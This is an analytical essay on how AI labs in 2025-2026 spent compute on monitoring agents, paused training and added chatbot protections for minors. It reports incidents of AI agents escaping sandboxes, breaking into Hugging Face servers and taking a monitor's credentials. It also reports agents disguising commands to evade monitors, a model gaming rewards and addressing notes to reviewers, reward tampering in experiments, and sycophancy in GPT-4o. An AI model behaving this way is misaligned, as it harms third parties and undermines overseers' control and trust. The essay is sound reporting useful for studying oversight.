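OpenAI had made a 20% commitment once before. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The wording left the timing open, so OpenAI could have kept its promise by using the computing power evenly, or by using almost none for three years and a great deal in the fourth.

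The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power the team received, so outsiders couldn't check.

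### What OpenAI monitored in early 2026

By early 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, reviewed each session with access to everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). Staff looked at the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The system caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming.

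According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is around 200 a month, which a small team can review, and many came from OpenAI's own tests. No real session triggered the highest severity level. The system also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but this is a modest test because employees report only what they notice.

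OpenAI monitored Codex, its coding agent, more fully than agents that staff used in other ways. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing by one employee each from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports their estimate that the system could monitor 99.2% of internal Codex traffic, which is close to OpenAI's own figure. For agents that used the company's stronger models through the API, they estimated only about 75–94%, with considerable uncertainty in both directions.

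The largest gap was in training and testing. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well, so a single run can include very many attempts with real tools. Rein and Kaufman found that OpenAI's system was not monitoring RL runs when they began testing it. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use of its best models and on those models' RL runs. OpenAI may have been counting other monitoring tools, since Rein and Kaufman examined only the system that looks for misalignment. The company acknowledges that it left out some training runs and other work in which models used tools.

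### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very capable research model used only internally, could exploit software flaws. According to its technical report, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped from the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributes this to the models' attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026).

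OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. During the break-in, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also obtained the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

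OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in production would have recognised this activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable detector and had not applied it to the work that most needed it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely tracking agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". But more coverage alone wouldn't have been enough, because in June a tool raised an alert and people let the test continue.

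### OpenAI's monitoring since August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's new monitoring system. Like Anthropic's later filters against weapons questions, the system works in stages, each using more computing than the one before. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. If they find something worrying, automated investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of theft, destruction, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

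OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, when staff are unsure about a serious alert, the work should stop unless someone can show that it is harmless. In June, the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it. The rule doesn't protect against people who are confident but wrong. It also makes false positives more expensive, because costly computers sit idle while the teams investigate.

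An alert and a decision together could still take an hour, and an agent can do a lot in that time. When OpenAI described its earlier system, it hoped faster monitoring would eventually allow checks before an action instead of after it.

The new requirement covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers every use with tools. Managers could turn down the Superalignment team's requests for computing one at a time, but a research team must now accept monitoring to run one of these jobs. The new commitment is therefore harder to neglect than the old one, though OpenAI can still change the rule.

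By the end of October OpenAI was monitoring every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring that run before a person responds: probes of the model's activations, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a fuller automated investigation. The company tests these layers on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, and audits current traffic for things the monitors missed. These tests matter because Rein and Kaufman had found several ways for an agent to evade the July system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Rein and Kaufman have not verified this.

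### What the 20% covers

OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", but says it varies a lot between workloads. The figure covers only running the models, so it excludes pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and the weight updates in RL. It also excludes the answers OpenAI's models give to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who described it as overhead on internal research.

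Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of computing a month: 40 on customers, 25 on pretraining and 35 on RL, evaluations and internal agents. Of those 35 units, 20 run models that the monitoring rule covers, and the other 15 update weights or run weaker models. Monitoring needs 20% of the 20 units, or 4 units, which raises OpenAI's total from 100 to 104. Apart from the 20%, these numbers are invented, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing. The more of its work OpenAI gives to agents, the closer monitoring would come to adding 20% to its total computing.

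eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. This would be slightly too high even for a cluster that did nothing except run monitored agents. For every 100 units of their work it would need another 20 for monitoring, which is a sixth of the 120 in total.

The 2023 promise was a share of yet another base, all the computing OpenAI had secured by the middle of that year. In the example, 20% of all computing would be 20 units a month, five times what monitoring takes. But OpenAI has far more computing now than in 2023, so the amount it promised then would be a much smaller share of today's total. The promised computing was also meant for the Superalignment team to invent new methods, whereas most of the monitoring budget goes to running existing ones.

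An overhead of 20% is still high next to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reported for its two-stage weapons filter. The first-stage detectors are probes, which add almost nothing, so nearly all of the overhead must come from the investigators, either because they run often or because each investigation uses a lot of computing. If an investigation used as much computing as the agent's own work, OpenAI would have to investigate about a fifth of all monitored activity to reach 20%. If it used four times as much, 5% would be enough. It seems more likely that each investigation uses a lot of computing, because an agent's session can run for hours and an investigator may have to read most of it to understand one suspicious step.

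It is unclear whether OpenAI would want to overstate or understate its estimate. It had the usual reason to make a new safeguard's overhead look small, but in August it also wanted credit for its sacrifices, and wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Anthropic's incidents and its change to live blocking

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside organisation ran the test environment and had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that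 test. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could measure the models' capabilities.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can show how common a behaviour is, but it is a poor way to catch rare events. If a company reviews 10% of its transcripts and three of them contain a break-in, it has a 73% chance of missing all three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Because the review takes place after the test, any harm from a break-in it does find has already happened.

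Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than OpenAI's procedure, in which people decide whether to stop the work, but the classifier covers a narrower set of problems. The extra delay before each action is also easier to accept in a test than in a product, because no user is waiting. Anthropic has given no figure for the computing power the classifier uses.

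| Activity | OpenAI before the incidents | OpenAI from August | Anthropic before the incidents | Anthropic from August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Only work it considered highest-risk | All those with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | A few live; otherwise a sample of transcripts afterwards | Live classifier that can block actions |
| RL training | OpenAI reports a focus on its best models; outside testers found no monitoring | All runs with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Automated review of training environments | Live classifier in higher-risk environments |
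| Other internal agents | Nearly all coding sessions, less of the API traffic | All use of Astra with tools as well | Coding agents, afterwards | Most agents, afterwards |

Both companies have to be careful with live monitoring during RL, because if a model scores worse whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, training may teach it to avoid detection rather than stop misbehaving. Anthropic modified its classifier for training to reduce this risk, and OpenAI's October account also addresses it. The later discussion of training methods covers a related worry, that training might make a model's written reasoning less honest.

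Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, and flawed training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The warnings came from automated monitors that look for these flaws, such as tasks in which a model can score well by cheating. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, a milder version of OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

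Because the July incidents took place on other organisations' computers, Anthropic also asked every outside group that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt similar practices. It asked them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to stop any run that exceeds its permitted scope. The testers therefore took on part of the work of containing the model.

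### Did the break-in lead to the spending?

OpenAI denies that the break-in was the only reason for its new monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The company also cited its model Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help.

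The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it worked out further safeguards, so Astra alone would probably have forced some changes. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described universal monitoring of Astra's work as an agent on the day OpenAI announced its finding, 11 days before the company published the 20% figure.

OpenAI had also added monitoring after an earlier problem, which it described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model built for very long tasks had misbehaved in ways OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring some access. It published this account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

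Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason when he told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz thinks this may have been the main reason. It overlaps with the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later came to see it as an example of misaligned behaviour.

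The details of the new rule suggest that the break-in did influence OpenAI. Concern about Astra explains why OpenAI decided to monitor everything Astra does with tools, but not why the rule for training and evaluations starts at the level of Sol, a weaker model that took part in the break-in. The agents had also escaped during evaluations, and when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what went wrong, it discusses how well safeguards covered evaluations. The timing also suggests that the break-in mattered, because OpenAI knew in May that models were getting out of their sandbox but let the testing continue until another company had been harmed.

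Anthropic offers only a rough comparison because it was also responding to OpenAI's experience. It began a company-wide security effort that included reassigning staff in April, when it had a dangerous new model but had not yet reported any break-in. It still left most evaluations without live monitoring until the incidents came to light. At both companies, more capable models seem to have led to a general tightening of security, while the incidents determined which gaps the companies closed and how soon. OpenAI might well have adopted similar monitoring without the break-in, but probably later and for fewer models.

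Outside pressure on OpenAI grew after the break-in became public. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others could study. On 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The warnings of May and June are directly relevant to that claim. The lawsuit came too late to explain the August decision, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble by then. The suit could have more influence on whether the monitoring lasts, because OpenAI would find it awkward to cut back a safeguard while defending its record in court.

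## Delaying training and releases

Anthropic and OpenAI held up training or releases several times in 2026, mostly for a few weeks. We might have expected companies to resist Leike's time-to-deployment tax most, because they can buy more computing power for monitoring but can't recover lost time. Also in 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have obliged it to stop for much longer than a few weeks.

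### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which led it to put classifiers on Claude Opus 4, also covered training. Axios reported that the company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them, and that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026. The new version relies more on a roadmap of safety work, published risk reports and a move towards outside review. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the old commitment if other developers made no similar ones, but many people had understood it as a promise to pause even if no other developer did.

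Anthropic thought it might, within two years, build models that the old policy would require it to protect from theft by state-backed hackers. Supporters of the change inside the company said they saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or severely restricting who could use the models, and they didn't expect rivals to wait.

They also doubted that one company pausing alone would persuade others to slow down. A company can go a long time without being able to show that its model is either safe or dangerous. Nine months after switching on its weapons filters as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. If it had stopped development on similar grounds, others might have thought it was raising a false alarm.

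Critics wanted companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible because they expected executives to find reasons to continue once a pause became expensive. The February revision fits that expectation fairly well. Even supporters of the revision credited the old policy with better protection against jailbreaks than Anthropic would otherwise have built. Anthropic kept the promises that took engineering and a modest amount of computing, but withdrew the one that might have required pausing for years. A long pause by one company might have done little for safety, but the decision still puts a rough upper limit on how much time Anthropic would give up alone.

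### The delays of 2026

The table lists the main delays that the two companies have disclosed.

| When | What the company delayed | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of an RL run | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training | The run, from an earlier saved copy |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments | Flawed training tasks outpaced the staff checking them | About a month | Testing and repair of existing environments |
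| April to early summer | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and paused most new features | Security risks were growing faster than its defences | Until each team met set conditions | Model development, with fewer researchers |
| July and August | OpenAI paused RL on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Some research, under new controls |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held its largest planned RL run | The break-in, Astra's hacking ability and signs of misalignment | More than two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
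| From July | Anthropic paused cybersecurity evaluations and riskier RL | Its own models' unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks for most of the RL | Lower-risk RL |
| Autumn | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | At most about seven weeks | Customers' use of released models |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | Other research |
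| November | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters were not good enough | Until the filters improve | Sales of existing models |
| From November | Anthropic began waiting before using new models for capabilities research | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | 14 days per model | Research with older models |

Anthropic made the first three changes before either company had reported a break-in. In February its staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in RL training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training.

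By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments, the tasks and simulated settings used to train models, faster than it could vet them. During the April freeze, it rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It readmitted flagged environments only after fixing them.

A later experiment suggests that the month was well spent. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments chosen because models could cheat in them. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. A normal mixture containing some flawed environments would probably do less damage.

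A model that cheats in training is also a worse product, so the rollback and the freeze were partly ordinary quality control. Moving 150 engineers was probably a bigger sacrifice, because product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work, and Anthropic still launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then cleared each kind of work separately. On 18 August, when the largest RL run was still on hold, OpenAI's executives would not estimate how long the new safety procedures would delay its work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted ten days later, after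 the company put new security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

Sam Altman gave two accounts of what caused the pause. In July he said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August he said no single event was decisive. Both accounts can be true if the break-in led to the two-week pause, as *Path to Astra* indicates, and wider worries about OpenAI's newest models prolonged the hold on the largest run.

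OpenAI soon had to stop again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that it had barred internet access during frontier training. Isolating risky work from the internet was one aim of the summer pause, so OpenAI probably ended that pause before its new controls were reliable. But it was willing to pause a second time, and for longer than two weeks if it stopped soon after the incident.

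Anthropic's November decisions are better evidence that a company will give up time without an emergency. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay in pretraining. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

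The pause in releases is a separate decision, although some news reports conflated the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that some launches were pushed back. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring. In June the company had released Fable 5 with a crude biology filter, but by November it was prepared to wait for better filters.

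Anthropic was also moving more of the people who make its models stronger to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and the teams that run the models, had moved indefinitely. More than 100 others were to follow, including several senior leaders. In April, Anthropic had reassigned mostly product engineers, and only temporarily.

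The two companies' summer pauses overlapped, but each was responding mainly to its own incidents. In mid-August Anthropic argued in a report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that OpenAI announced a pause days later. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. No rival appears to have matched the November delay in the days after Amodei announced it.

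### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that research and development continue in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with research for those six weeks.

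The 14-day wait applies again to every model that advances the frontier, so it can cause more delay than it first appears to. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to this wait while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and 3.5–5 months, with wide uncertainty.

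Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results are not independent confirmation. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

These forecasts don't account for how Anthropic uses the extra time. Six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. The forecasts also don't measure what Anthropic could lose if its next product reaches customers up to six weeks late. A delay can therefore be expensive for one company while barely slowing the development of dangerous AI.

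### Why the delays were short

In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls the six-week November delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do much damage. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that it made an expensive accident less likely. Rumours of an AI breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating, so one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

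The delay might also have set Anthropic back less than it appeared. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between pretraining runs and would spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, employee-like access, so they may be able to check whether the pause is real.

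Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that, across its wider record, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had little choice.

Firms may also pause to keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its August pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. Amodei sees recruitment as a way to spread good practice. New employees at Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

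Alternatively, competition may have kept the delays short. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

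The best evidence for this reading is that Anthropic waits less time on its own than it wants the law to require of everyone. It waits 14 days, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90. Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment, which may explain some of the gap, but competition probably explains much of it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate.

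The two readings are compatible. Both companies accepted delays of weeks, sometimes without an incident forcing them to, and those weeks had some value in a close race. Neither stopped all its frontier work, and nothing they did in 2026 suggests that either would accept a delay of many months while its rivals continued.

### The case for binding every laboratory

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without any of them losing its commercial advantage. Some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, so the government would have to support them. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that with today's models an extra year or two "could greatly reduce the risk". Gould and Bostock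 point out that a 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block training or releases when safety lags behind capability. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing for AI research because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

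Lifland supports several of these measures but prefers the limits on computing, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause and an attempt at an international deal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that domestic regulation may be a good place to start.

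The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of the July statement, which Amodei also signed. Critics called it virtue signalling, naive about China and an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. They also objected that the laboratories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic proposal, and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

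The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for some parts of Amodei's plan than for others. A large company can easily afford mandatory tests and resident evaluators, while a small competitor might struggle if the rules covered it. But the waiting period would delay whichever company has the most capable model, which would often be Anthropic, and could help its rivals catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, positions that a company mainly seeking protection would be unlikely to take.

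Any laboratory could stop now without a law, but it would bear the whole commercial loss while its rivals continued. The proposed law is meant to solve this problem. It would work only if outsiders could check that every company had slowed down, and Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step towards such checks.

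## Protections for teenagers and vulnerable users of chatbots

Some safeguards make people use a product less. Flattery and long emotional conversations with a chatbot can harm people but also keep many users coming back. OpenAI had used human ratings to make InstructGPT safer and more popular, but in April 2025 it found that ratings could also make a model less safe even as it became more popular.

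### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

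None of the automated tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, so they didn't catch it. The company then tried several candidate versions on a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and prolong conversations.

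OpenAI says a few testers had subjective doubts about an update with good results, and it had to decide whether to hold the update back. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had no figure to weigh against the gain in daily use. They could have had one, because Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It gave up little by doing so, because the update was only days old and was embarrassing the company. OpenAI also did not remove all the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman had described the restored version, from March, as too sycophantic as well, but going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

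OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a release, even if users in live tests liked the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the opinions of hands-on testers and sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers. Under these rules, testers' doubts can stop a release, but someone still has to reject a version that would increase use.

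### A safer model that people liked less

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm. But it does mean that a rise in daily use is poor evidence that a chatbot is good for people.

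In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk.

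Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The percentages help explain the pressure against making a chatbot colder. If every user with possible signs of psychosis had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.1% of its users. A colder personality affects everyone, so even a slight drop in how often people return would reduce use by far more.

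OpenAI kept GPT-5 and improved its responses to people in distress, but it let customers choose a friendlier personality and announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. Altman said the company could relax its restrictions because it had mitigated the serious mental health problems. OpenAI was making part of the protection optional, although a friendly tone is not necessarily sycophantic and the safeguards for people in distress remained in place. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may be especially likely to choose the friendlier personality.

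### Lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

The table sets the main legal and official actions beside the changes that companies made.

| Date | Legal or official action | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | The company limits sexual conversations with minors on the same day |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI withdraws the flattering update |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
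| Early August 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI lists planned safeguards on the same day |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about chatbots and children | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors |
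| 25 November 2025 | | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several suits | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages; Meta pauses teenagers' access to AI characters |
| March 2026 | A jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024 after forming a close attachment to its chatbots. The company announced its first restrictions on the day his mother, Garcia, sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Over the following year it added reminders of how long users had spent on the app, filtered characters and a way for parents to see how their children used it.

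On 29 October 2025 Character.AI went much further, immediately limiting under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and saying it would end such chats completely by 25 November. Its daily users spent an average of 70–80 minutes on the platform, so the interim limit probably affected only the heavier users. Minors could still use other features, including interactive "Stories" (*Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*).

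SiliconANGLE (2025) put the loss at about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. That figure is uncertain because it depends on the ages users gave, and teenagers have a reason to say they are older. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected more teenagers to leave. But he also said, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, that earlier protections had already driven away much of the company's under-18 audience. The final ban therefore hurt Character.AI less than it would have in 2024, and by late 2025 that audience was also a source of lawsuits.

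To enforce the ban, Character.AI estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose. It can also use an outside verification service and, if that fails, facial recognition or identity documents. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the announcement immediately raised questions about these checks.

Even a fairly accurate age check would inconvenience many adults. Suppose 2 million of the 20 million users are minors, and the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. (These error rates are invented.) It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, a third of everyone flagged. Those adults would then have to submit a photograph or document, or leave.

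### OpenAI's protections for minors

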